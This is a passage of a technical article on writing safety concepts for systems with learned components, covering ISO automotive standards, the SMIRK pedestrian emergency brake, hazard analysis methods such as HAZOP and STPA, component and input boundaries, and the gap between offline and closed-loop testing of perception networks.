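# Safety concepts for systems with machine-learning components: hazard boundaries, risk allocation and the design document

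## From hazard to safety concept, and what a learned component changes

A safety concept is the part of a system's design that sets out which hazards the system can cause, which of its parts must prevent them, and how well each part must do so. Engineers write one for any system that could injure people by behaving incorrectly, such as a car's brakes, an aircraft's flight controls or a factory press. They developed the method for parts whose behaviour people specify and program. Many systems now also contain a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, usually a neural network, together with the processing that can't be separated from it. A learned component will sometimes give a wrong answer even when nothing in it has broken, and the safety concept has to allow for that.

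The usual method for road vehicles comes from ISO 26262, a series of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It adapts an older general standard, IEC 61508, to the electrical and electronic systems of vehicles. Aviation, machinery and nuclear plants have their own standards, with similar steps under other names.

### From hazard to requirement: an emergency brake

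Automatic emergency braking is simple enough to show the whole chain from hazard to safety concept. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case (a structured argument for safety, with its evidence) for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake. SMIRK runs in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real car.

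Safety work begins by defining the system, which ISO calls the item. SMIRK, a driver-assistance system for rural roads, brakes only for pedestrians; its designers assume that another system deals with large animals. A radar tracks objects ahead, and software calculates the time to collision for each. When that time falls below four seconds, a neural network classifies the part of the camera image where the radar found the object as a pedestrian or not. A further check rejects images unlike those in the training data. If the network recognizes a pedestrian and the check accepts the image, SMIRK brakes at full power. The car is the encompassing system, meaning the whole in which the learned component works. SMIRK's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and weather conditions it was designed for.

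The next step is to search for hazards. A hazard is a state of the encompassing system that can lead to harm in some circumstances, such as a car braking hard on an open road for no reason. A wrong label inside the neural network is not a hazard by itself, though it can lead to one. In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018) searched systematically for the hazards of a vehicle that drives without a human on the hard shoulder of German motorways to shield road workers. They borrowed a technique from the chemical industry and combined each function of the vehicle with guide words such as "erroneous", "too large" or "physically not possible". For instance, combining "plan a trajectory" with "physically not possible" gives a planned turn that the vehicle cannot make. They then paired every malfunction with a scene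 to form a hazardous event, because a malfunction can hurt somebody only in particular surroundings.

In a workshop on SMIRK, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it might brake when it should not, which they call ghost braking.

Engineers then rate each hazardous event. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists the three scales in ISO 26262: severity (how bad the injuries could be), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the driver or someone else can still avert the harm). The ratings do not take into account any safety measures that the designers plan to add.

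Borg and colleagues judged a missed pedestrian very severe but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. They judged ghost braking severe and almost uncontrollable. Ghost braking is a new danger that SMIRK introduces. Missing a pedestrian is the failure SMIRK exists to prevent, but when it doesn't brake, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it, unless they have come to rely on it.

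Such ratings also depend on how finely the analysts divide the situations. Bagschik and colleagues deliberately kept their scenes coarse. For example, they classed the weather only as within or outside the vehicle's limits. A very detailed scene is rare, so it gets a lower exposure rating and can receive laxer requirements than the danger warrants.

Each hazard then gets a safety goal, a top-level requirement that the hazard must not occur or must stay under control. SMIRK has one such requirement, which is that the system shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" covers missed pedestrians, and the "only if" covers ghost braking.

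From the goal the engineers derive safety requirements and allocate them to parts of the architecture. Borg and colleagues gave both halves of the sentence to the pedestrian recognition component. It must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar reports less than four seconds to collision, and it must reject input that does not resemble the training data. They then put numbers on this:

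- 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres
- no more than 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres
- false positives in no more than 0.1% of images
- in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, no pedestrian missed in more than one of the five

The requirement thus went from covering "all valid scenarios" to accepting a 93% success rate. Nobody would write a requirement for an ordinary program that allowed a wrong result one time in fourteen. Some allowance for error is unavoidable with a learned component, so the rest of the safety concept has to show that the car is safe enough despite those errors.

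### Functional and technical safety concepts

ISO divides the safety concept into two levels. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (ISO, 2018) places the functional safety concept directly after the hazard analysis. This concept records what the system must achieve and which logical part must achieve it, without specifying particular chips or code. Part 4 (ISO, 2018) covers the technical safety concept, which records how hardware and software will achieve this.

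For an emergency brake, a functional requirement might be that the car brakes at full power only if a plausibility check confirms the network's output. The technical concept would then specify the processor that runs the check, the deadline for its result, and the circuit that cancels the brake request if the result is late. A guard is an element, like this check, that supervises the learned component at run time and can block or override it.

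Engineers decide how coarse the logical parts should be. Mohan, Törngren and Behere (2017), in *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving*, found that ISO 26262 gives no specific guidance on this. In their work on highly automated driving, they used whole electronic control units as the building blocks, because manufacturers reuse these units across vehicles and already know how they fail. They tried their method on the service brakes of trucks made by the Swedish company Scania. Its main purpose is to find where an existing design implicitly depends on a human driver. For example, a fault monitor that mainly lights a red warning lamp is a reasonable measure if someone is there to see the lamp and stop, but not in a driverless truck. Relying on a driver also affects the ratings, since a failure that a driver notices quickly and can control may get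 a lower integrity level.

An integrity level grades how much rigour is required. Road vehicles use the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A, the lowest, to D. Industrial standards use SILs, and aviation uses DALs. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains that a safety goal takes its ASIL from the hazard, and every requirement derived from the goal inherits it. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. The level determines which methods engineers should use. For example, for handling software errors, ISO 26262 highly recommends graceful degradation at levels C and D, and independent parallel redundancy only at D. Under certain conditions, engineers may split a requirement between independent parts that each carry a lower level.

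Most safety concepts also name a safe state, the condition the system should reach when something goes wrong. The unmanned vehicle of Bagschik and colleagues has a mode for this, Safe Halt, in which it stops within the shortest possible distance. A full stop would be the wrong safe state for an emergency brake, because stopping unexpectedly on a fast road is the ghost-braking hazard. Its safe state is more likely to be "function off, driver informed". For automated driving, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a companion standard on the *Safety of the intended functionality*, uses the related term minimal risk condition for a vehicle state that reduces risk when the vehicle cannot complete its trip. The fallback is the simpler behaviour that takes over and brings the system to that state.

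Any set of safety measures leaves some residual risk, which nobody expects to be zero. ISO asks for the absence of "unreasonable" risk, meaning risk that people would judge unacceptable "in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition leaves much open to interpretation, so developers need an acceptance criterion. One of ISO's examples is a limit of one accident per given number of kilometres, taken from traffic statistics.

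### What training changes

Salay and colleagues reviewed the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011, to find where machine learning breaks its assumptions. Both the standard and machine learning have changed since, but their list of the difficulties is still useful.

ISO 26262 follows the V-model, in which engineers refine requirements step by step and then verify each step of the implementation against its specification. "Identify pedestrians" is a good top-level requirement, but the next level down needs a definition of a pedestrian that a programmer can implement and a tester can check, and nobody has one. A set of training images is used instead, and such a set is always incomplete. Work following Spanfelner and colleagues suggests that categories of this kind may be impossible to specify fully. If so, the missing specification is also the reason for using a learned component. Partial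 specifications are still possible. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall can filter out some false detections.

Code review does not help much either, because a human reader can learn almost nothing from a neural network's weights. Salay and colleagues checked the 75 software techniques that ISO 26262 lists. Of the 34 that apply to individual software units, about 40% had no meaning for a trained model, such as the rule against using a variable name for several purposes. Others still apply, including boundary-value tests and fault injection, which for a network can mean breaking links or changing weights at random. However, many of the highly recommended techniques that still apply belong to the lower ASILs, so they are least helpful for the highest-risk functions.

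A network with fixed weights normally gives the same output whenever it receives exactly the same image, so its errors are in that sense systematic, like a programming bug. But no one can list the images it gets wrong, and traffic and weather determine which of those images it encounters. The errors therefore seem random to the driver, and engineers describe them with rates, as they do failures of worn-out hardware.

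The resemblance to hardware is only partial, because a network's misses may not be independent. Suppose, using SMIRK's figures, that a network misses a pedestrian in 7% of images. If the misses were independent, about 4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. But at ten images per second, consecutive images are nearly identical. If the 7% consists of people in dark coats at dusk, the network fails for the whole approach, and up to 7% of sequences go wrong. Both results are well above the 1% that the sequence requirement allows. A single error rate per image is therefore a poor guide to how often the car will fail to brake. Salay and colleagues add that the measured rate is only a statistical estimate and that the rate in service may differ from it.

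Retraining can alter every weight in the network, and even a second run on the same data may produce a different model. This makes its effects harder to trace than those of a bug fix, which changes only a few lines of code. Better performance on dark coats may come with worse performance elsewhere, so engineers cannot simply carry over the earlier safety assessment. For similar reasons, Salay and colleagues advised against end-to-end designs, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such designs have no stable internal parts to which engineers could allocate safety requirements.

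They also described a hazard that can arise without any error in the usual sense, when a driver trusts the system too much and stops watching the road. ISO 26262 defines a hazard only in terms of harm from "malfunctioning behaviour", and they wanted a broader definition. When ISO later adopted the ISO 26262 definition for ISO 21448, it replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous".

### Three kinds of cause

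That change of a word reflects a distinction that any safety concept with a learned component has to make. Suppose an emergency brake fails to react to a woman crossing the road with an umbrella. If a memory chip failed and corrupted one of the network's weights, the cause is a random hardware failure. If a programmer swapped the colour channels of the input image, the cause is a systematic fault in the code. If the chip and the code both work as designed but the training data contained hardly any umbrellas, the cause is a functional insufficiency, which is a limit of specification or performance that leads to wrong behaviour although no part has broken.

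ISO gives a similar example of ghost braking, in which an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's limited accuracy. The triggering condition is ISO's term for the circumstances that expose it, such as the sign's appearance and position. An insufficiency can have no effect for years until its triggering condition occurs.

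Distinguishing the causes is useful in practice because their remedies differ. Self-tests and spare hardware deal with failing chips, and a coding fault can be corrected once it is found. Neither approach helps in the umbrella case, because the network would pass every self-test and an identical second copy would make the same mistake at the same moment. Better data, an additional sensor, a guard that works differently from the network or a narrower operational design domain might help.

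The line between systematic faults and insufficiencies is not entirely clear. Salay and colleagues counted a poor training set as a fault and concluded that failure analysis needed nothing new, because the result is always a wrong output for some input. ISO acknowledges in ISO 21448 that insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but treats them separately because ISO 26262 covers only departures from an intended function that is assumed to be safe. That assumption is doubtful for a learned component, so ISO's separation is more useful for writing a safety concept than counting insufficiencies as faults.

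### Which standard covers what

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, meaning random hardware failures and systematic faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies in functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms, and foreseeable misuse by drivers. The newest of the three, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers systematic errors, random hardware errors and "output insufficiencies" together for AI elements in vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which is less formal than a full standard.

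A single product can fall under several of these standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines a learned component that estimates the charge of a car battery. The trained model and the AI system around it fall under ISO/PAS 8800, while a conventional pre-processing step stays under ISO 26262 even when it is part of the AI system. ISO 21448 does not apply because the function uses no complex sensors. An emergency braking system with a camera would need all three.

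*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) finds ISO/PAS 8800 the most thorough on machine learning, but concludes that existing standards, even together, do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks in driving. It also notes that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. This slightly understates the coverage of ISO 21448, whose introduction refers to machine learning and whose scope includes the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms.

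ISO is also rewriting much of this material. In October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, as the first part of a planned ISO 8800 series. A new edition of ISO 26262 has reached the draft standard stage, according to the October 2026 entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*. *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, shows that Part 3, which covers the functional safety concept, is to be renamed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level".

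## Where the boundary around a learned component is drawn

A requirement such as "identify pedestrians" applies to some part of the system, and engineers have to decide which part before they can test the requirement. In the SMIRK emergency brake, that part could be the neural network alone, the network together with its check for unfamiliar images, or everything between the camera and the brake request. Designers settle this by drawing boundaries around the encompassing system, the learned component, and the inputs for which the component has to work.

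### The edge of the encompassing system

Engineers look for hazards at the system's outermost boundary, so they miss some if they draw it too tightly. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, use a definition from system safety engineering, in which the boundary encloses whatever designers, developers or automated agents can control to some degree. They give the example of a firm repairing a roof, which can fence the edges of that roof but not those of the house next door.

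For an emergency brake, the boundary usually runs around the vehicle. The driver behind is outside it because the manufacturer cannot control how closely people follow. But that driver is a large part of what makes ghost braking dangerous, so engineers record following traffic as part of the environment and account for it when they rate the hazard.

Software that only gives advice needs a wider boundary. One of the systems that Rismani and colleagues studied is a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that estimates how likely a premature baby is to develop late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, before doctors suspect it. A wrong estimate causes harm when a clinician relies on it, for example by putting off tests because the estimate is low. The encompassing system therefore has to include the clinician, because an analysis that stopped at the software's output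 would find no hazards.

### The edge of the component

Camera images usually pass through several steps before a decision is made. One program cleans up the image, a network labels the objects in it, a tracker links the labels from one image to the next, and a vote over several images determines whether to act. Even if only the network was trained, some of the other steps may belong inside the component boundary.

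A practical test is whether engineers can specify and verify a step without reference to the trained model. Correcting lens distortion passes this test because the right answer depends only on the lens. Scaling each image's brightness by the average of the training images fails because that average changes with the training data, and a network may perform badly if the software applies the wrong one. This step therefore belongs inside the boundary.

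*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* describes two nested boundaries in ISO/PAS 8800. The outer boundary encloses the AI system, an element that contains one or more AI components. Engineers allocate safety requirements to the AI system as a whole, so its conventional steps can help meet them.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines the component as the trained model and the hardware and software it runs on, but applies the detailed machine-learning requirements to the model alone. If a correct label arrives too late because the processor was busy, that is a failure of the component but not of the model.

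Whether a vote is inside or outside the component makes a large difference to the numbers in the component's requirement. Take again the network that misses a pedestrian in 7% of images, and suppose that the car brakes if the network detects one in at least three of five images. The vote would miss about 0.3% of pedestrians if the errors were independent, but 7% if every error came from a dark coat that made the network miss the pedestrian in all five images. When the vote is inside the component, the requirement applies to the vote's result, so the developers have to deal with the errors caused by dark coats. When the vote is outside, the network's own requirement has to limit how strongly its errors cluster. Moving the post-processing inside the component also changed the component's requirement in an aircraft braking system.

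### The edge of the input space

The third line separates the inputs the component must handle from those it need not. It has to be defined both by meaning and by data format. The definition by meaning is the operational design domain, such as rural roads, daylight, and adults and children on foot. The data format includes the image size, colour channel order, frame rate and camera type. A stop-sign detector, for instance, needs limits on weather and distance as well as on pixels.

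Hawkins and colleagues give examples of both from medicine. A network that screens X-ray images for cancer may perform differently on different machines or at different settings, so its description must list the machines and settings that hospitals may use. Specifying the format alone isn't enough for models that predict which COVID-19 patients will die in intensive care, because these models are highly sensitive to the criteria for admission, which vary between hospitals and with the number of free beds. A record from a crowded hospital can have every field filled in correctly and still describe a kind of patient that was rare in the training data.

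A few lines of ordinary code can reject an image of the wrong size. Recognizing that a correctly formatted image shows an unfamiliar situation is much harder, and SMIRK uses a separate check for it. The boundary may also move once the system is in use. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving AI safety requirements from sources that include definitions of the input space and insufficiencies found during operation.

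### From system requirements to component requirements

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, begins by fixing these lines in writing. It has six stages, running from scoping to deployment, and concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. In the scoping stage, engineers assemble four inputs:

- the system's safety requirements, including how much risk is acceptable and how the component's output could contribute to each hazard
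- a description of the environment in which the system operates
- a description of the system's architecture, including how the component connects to sensors, actuators and other parts
- a description of the component itself, covering its role, its scope and its interfaces

From these they work out what the component must do to control the risk. Hawkins and colleagues give an example for a self-driving car: when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the object detection component shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. The requirement doesn't mention neural networks or accuracy figures. It would apply equally to a component that used laser scanning and hand-written rules, and a road safety expert who knows nothing about machine learning can judge whether it is right.

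How demanding this requirement is depends on the architecture. If a conventional sensor also detects pedestrians, the learned component may not have to perform as well. A human check can have the same effect, for instance when an independent clinician examines each X-ray after the network. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to allow for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. A clinician who nearly always agrees with the network provides much less protection than a truly independent check would.

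Engineers translate the requirement into terms that suit a model only in the second stage. "In their correct position" becomes a limit on bounding boxes, the rectangles that a detector draws around objects. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. This limit is easy to measure, but it covers only part of the original requirement, since a detector that drew no boxes would comply with it. The developers need further requirements for missed pedestrians and for boxes that are too small or in the wrong place. Keeping the original requirement on file lets a reviewer notice when one of these is absent.

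The scoping stage also produces the top level of an assurance argument. Its main claim is that the component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment. The correctness of those requirements is an explicit assumption, and the safety case for the whole system has to provide the evidence for it. A component can therefore be dangerous even if its own safety case has no flaws, because the allocation may be wrong.

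### From a wrong output to a hazard

To make the allocation, engineers need to know which wrong outputs matter. They ask how each output at the component's interface could deviate from what the next part of the system requires. The table lists these deviations for an emergency brake that works broadly like SMIRK but also takes the pedestrian's position from the camera and combines this with data from other sensors.

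| Wrong output | What happens next | Hazard for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: no label for a real pedestrian | The software sends no brake request | The car fails to brake |
| False: a "pedestrian" label for a roadside post | The car brakes at full power | Ghost braking |
| Late: the right label after a delay | The car brakes after the last useful moment | The car cannot stop in time |
| Misplaced: the right label in the wrong position | The software confuses a person on the road with one on the pavement | Failure to brake, or ghost braking |
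| Overconfident: a wrong label with a high score | The software gives too little weight to the other sensors | Either of the two, with one safeguard fewer |

Tests of a model often leave out the last three rows. Accuracy figures do not measure delay, but a vehicle at 60 km/h travels more than eight metres in half a second. Overconfidence has no effect on a system that uses only the label, but it becomes dangerous when another component uses the confidence score to decide whether to trust the label. Engineers therefore need to know how the rest of the system uses the model's output before they can judge the error.

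### An underwater vehicle at three levels

Bagschik and colleagues' method of combining functions with guide words is a form of hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) adapted HAZOP to learned components in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* and tried it on an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and steer into it. Software prepares the vehicle's camera images, and YOLO, a widely used object-detection network, locates objects in them. A planner then uses the locations to choose a path. Their method, HILLS, repeats the analysis at the levels of the system, the process of developing the model, and the inside of the network.

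At the system level, they applied the guide word "no" to the flow of data from the camera. If the data stops briefly, the vehicle takes no action and the current pushes it about, possibly into an unsafe area. They called this hazard an erratic trajectory. Their remedies included an acoustic guidance system, a route mapped in advance and a rule to keep the maximum safe distance when uncertain. If the camera fails permanently, the vehicle may run short of power. Their remedy for this was a monitor that detects blank images.

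The system-level analysis also showed that misclassification could cause a crash, but it could not identify every remedy. Some remedies depend on how people trained the model, and a diagram of the vehicle does not show steps such as labelling images. At the development level, Qi and colleagues drew labelling, data collection, preprocessing and the choice of training settings as separate boxes. They could then trace low accuracy to wrong labels caused by human error, with routine label checks as one remedy. For data collection, they considered an attacker who contaminates the images and proposed checking where the data came from. They called such findings latent hazards because a bad label cannot cause an accident until it affects what the vehicle does.

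The analysis is less convincing as safety engineering inside the network. One remedy for imprecise feature extraction is to use more layers, which is ordinary advice on building networks. Qi and colleagues assume that remedies at the higher levels are easier, and they allow analysts to stop before the innermost level if they have already dealt with every hazard.

HILLS is weakest at connecting the levels. It does this mainly by matching guide words, so that "no localisation" at the development level might be linked to "no action" at the system level. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this works only when the experts happen to choose the same words. They also sketched a probabilistic model of the links, but with made-up probabilities. The analysis therefore produces a longer list of causes without showing how much each contributes to an erratic trajectory. The example is still a good argument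 for describing the component twice, once as a part of the vehicle and once as a product of particular data, labels and training settings.

### Hazards without a wrong output

Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. Unlike HAZOP, it doesn't assume that problems arise only when something deviates from the intended design. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent, the system boundary and the hazards. They then diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. Next they look for unsafe control actions, such as acting at the wrong time or failing to act. Finally, they work out the circumstances that could cause each one.

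Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to the sepsis model, to image generators that artists use for storyboards, and to a reinforcement-learning system under development in Canada that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. The insulin system acts without human approval. One unsafe control action might be to inject a full dose just after the patient has injected insulin by hand. The algorithm may have calculated the dose correctly from the readings it had, and the patient may have followed a doctor's advice. A list of wrong outputs would probably omit this case, but it is easy to see in a diagram that shows both the algorithm and the patient controlling blood sugar.

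Rismani and colleagues concluded that the steps of STPA apply to AI, with adjustments for opaque models and complex outputs. They base this on their own experience with three cases, which they studied in unequal depth. The lead author met the insulin researchers monthly for eight months, but relied mainly on a published article for the sepsis model. Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to carry out and explain than STPA. HAZOP suits the component's output interface well, while STPA is more useful at the boundary of the larger system, especially where people share control.

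### Classifying the use of AI

Where the boundary is drawn also determines which rules a designer can apply. Existing functional safety standards seldom deal with AI, and some forbid it. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces in full, classifies AI along two axes, the first of which is how the system uses it.

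| Usage level | Where the AI technology is |
|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make automatic decisions |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automatic decisions (for example, in diagnostics) |
| B1 | Only in the development of the system, for a function where automatic decisions are possible |
| B2 | Only in the development of the system, without automatic decisions |
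| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour |

The second axis is the type of technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology entirely under existing standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. A component may mix classes. For example, the code libraries a neural network runs on can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely Class II or III.

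At levels A1 to C, Class I technology follows existing standards, Class II must meet an extended set of requirements, and Class III has no accepted route. At level D, existing methods are enough for all three classes. A designer with a Class III network can therefore either seek enough evidence for the network to qualify as Class II or change the architecture so that the network cannot affect the safety function. A model may continue to learn during operation only at level D.

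That makes level D attractive, and designers may be too quick to claim it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that shows operators where leaking hydrogen is likely to spread. It assigns the model to level D because an independent, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. But if a misleading display delays the operators' response to a leak, the shutdown system may have to act more often. TR 5469's example of level C is a change in how often the safety system has to act. Level C therefore seems the better fit, and it would rule out the online updating that the paper mentions as an advantage of level D.

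Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, has a more basic objection to TR 5469, which describes an AI capability as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that draws on it. TR 5469 treats the algorithm much like conventional software. Ladkin compares this with a modified F-15 that NASA flew in the early 2000s, in which a neural network adjusted the commands to the control surfaces. The network was part of the controller, where TR 5469's description would place conventional code. Ladkin also stresses that the network outputs a command and not a prediction, but this point is weaker because TR 5469 mentions prediction only as an example. For adaptive controllers, the component boundary probably has to enclose the whole controller.

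As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements, but Ladkin notes that courts may still treat it as a guide to accepted practice. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence* describes the requirements as a supplement to existing functional safety standards. Experts in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together, according to the British standards body BSI.

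The series was still unfinished in late 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. MassRobotics warned in its notice for a June webinar, *ISO/IEC TS 22440*, that the content might change, and in October the hydrogen paper described the specification as under development.

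### Ways around the boundary

A component boundary shows the connections that the designers intended. Hazards can also get past it by routes that appear on no interface list:

- Shared sensors can mislead several parts at once. In SMIRK, the radar selects the part of the image that the network examines, so if the radar misses a pedestrian, neither the network nor the check on its input gets a chance to help. The network in NASA's F-15 received the same sensor data as the conventional controller. The underwater vehicle's acoustic guidance is a better arrangement, because it can still work when the camera fails.
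- Shared computers allow a network to interfere with other software even when all its answers are correct, for instance by using so much memory or processor time that a guard responds late. TR 5469 suggests sandboxes or hypervisors, which keep programs on the same machine apart. They do not help if the whole machine loses power.
- Shared training data can give different networks the same blind spot. If two networks learned from the same images and hardly any showed umbrellas, both may miss the woman with the umbrella, however different their designs. Shared labelling mistakes are harder to detect. When the same mistake occurs in the training and test data, a network that has learned it will pass the test.
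- People may come to rely on the output. Tesla's Autopilot requires the driver to monitor it, but Ladkin cites at least two fatal crashes in which the car failed to recognize an obstacle and the driver did not react. A safety concept that counts on the driver as a backup has to allow for the driver paying less attention as the system improves, because long periods without errors give people little reason to keep watching.

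## Finding which component errors lead to a hazard

Engineers cannot tell from a list of possible wrong outputs which ones will hurt someone, because most errors are harmless most of the time. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that mistakes an animal crossing the road for a pedestrian. The car stops anyway. The same mistake could matter if the software used the label to predict where the animal would go next.

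### Error rates and risk

Standard scores for object detectors give every miss the same weight. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers the score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They instead rated each missed object by the hardest braking needed to avoid it, and each phantom object by the total speed the car would lose by braking for it. In two large sets of driving recordings, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

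Weighting errors this way can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In one dataset, CenterPoint reported more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its phantoms would have caused about a third less unnecessary braking because AB3DMOT's lasted longer. The scores overstate the danger because the calculation ignores lanes. About 90% of the missed cars it rated critical in that dataset were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend the calculation for choosing which errors to investigate, not as a substitute for testing the whole system.

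The effect of a perception failure on safety also depends on the driving situation. In the model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a given probability of perception failure reduces safety more on an open road than at an intersection when speed is high, and less when speed is low.

The clustering of errors also matters, as in the example of the dark coats. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped car. The moving car's tracker loses the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash.

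A vehicle can also crash when its detection is good. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examines planners that turn sensor data directly into a path. Between 71% and 85% of their collisions involved an object that the planner had detected.

### Testing the model alone and in the vehicle

Developers usually test a model offline, by comparing its outputs with the right answers for a fixed set of recordings. In a closed-loop test, the outputs control a real or simulated vehicle and so affect what its sensors record next. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) compares the two methods for three networks that steer a car from camera images, using 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed the offline test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and it passed the closed-loop test if the car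 stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

The two tests disagreed in 41, 57 and 54 of the 90 scenarios for the three networks. In all but two of these 152 cases, the network passed offline and failed in the simulated car. In one scenario, every steering error was smaller than one degree, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre.

The drift occurs because small errors add up. In an offline test, the next image comes from a drive in which someone else kept the car in its lane, so an error does not affect what the system sees next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives other reasons why offline and closed-loop results disagree. Offline scores often penalize manoeuvres that are as good as the recorded one but different, and the other road users in a recording cannot react. Closed-loop results depend on details of the controller and the simulator.

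Closed-loop tests are slow, so researchers have looked for offline scores that predict their results. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction errors could drive very differently. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) put 16 object detectors into a full driving system and found that average precision, the most common score, predicted driving less well than a broader score from the nuScenes dataset. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 driving models in a simulator. Two offline scores that had looked promising in simpler tests correlated with driving quality at only 0.22 and 0.56. Giving more weight to errors where the model was uncertain raised the correlation to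 0.69.

The highest figure comes from *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compared published results for eight planners. An offline score that combines collisions, lane departures and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. The collision part alone reached only 0.45, partly because the closed-loop score also penalizes slow driving. The planner with the best offline collision record ranked third overall offline but fifth in the closed loop, because it drove too cautiously. A safety concept needs the rate of each hazard, so even a perfect prediction of such a mixed score would not be enough.

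### Defining the hazard boundary

Sharifi and colleagues pair a scenario with a component behaviour. The scenario is the road, the weather, the traffic and the vehicle's mission. The component behaviour is the sequence of inputs and outputs of the learned component during that scenario. A pair is unsafe if running the vehicle with it violates a given safety requirement, and safe otherwise. The hazard boundary divides the unsafe pairs from the safe ones in the very large space of possible pairs.

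The boundary cannot be sharp, because simulators move some pedestrians at random, so the same pair may have a different outcome on another run, and because other networks in the vehicle may react very differently to two nearly identical outputs. Sharifi and colleagues therefore define unsafe regions by their proportion of unsafe pairs. A region is 5%-unsafe if more than 5% of its pairs are unsafe, and an expert on the application chooses the percentage.

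To find out how close a pair is to the boundary, they look at its neighbourhood, which consists of all pairs within a set distance of it. They divide the number of unsafe pairs simulated there by the number of all pairs simulated there, and calculate a confidence interval for this share. If L and U are the lower and upper ends of the interval and t is the threshold, the pair's fitness is:

fitness = max(|U − t|, |L − t|) / max(t, 1 − t)

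A lower fitness value is better, and zero would put the pair exactly on the boundary. For example, with a threshold of 5%, a neighbourhood with an unsafe share of 0.1 ± 0.05 has an interval from 0.05 to 0.15. The farther end is 0.10 from the threshold, and dividing by 0.95 gives a fitness of 0.105. For a share of 0.5 ± 0.1, the farther end is 0.6, which is 0.55 from the threshold, so the fitness is 0.579 and this pair is much farther from the boundary. Because the formula uses the farther end, a neighbourhood with few simulations and a wide interval gets a poor value even if its estimated share is exactly on the threshold.

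The percentage gives every pair in a region equal weight, but on the road some pairs occur daily and others never, so it does not measure risk. The confidence interval also assumes independent samples, whereas an evolutionary search is designed to create new pairs that resemble earlier ones.

### Searching with two populations

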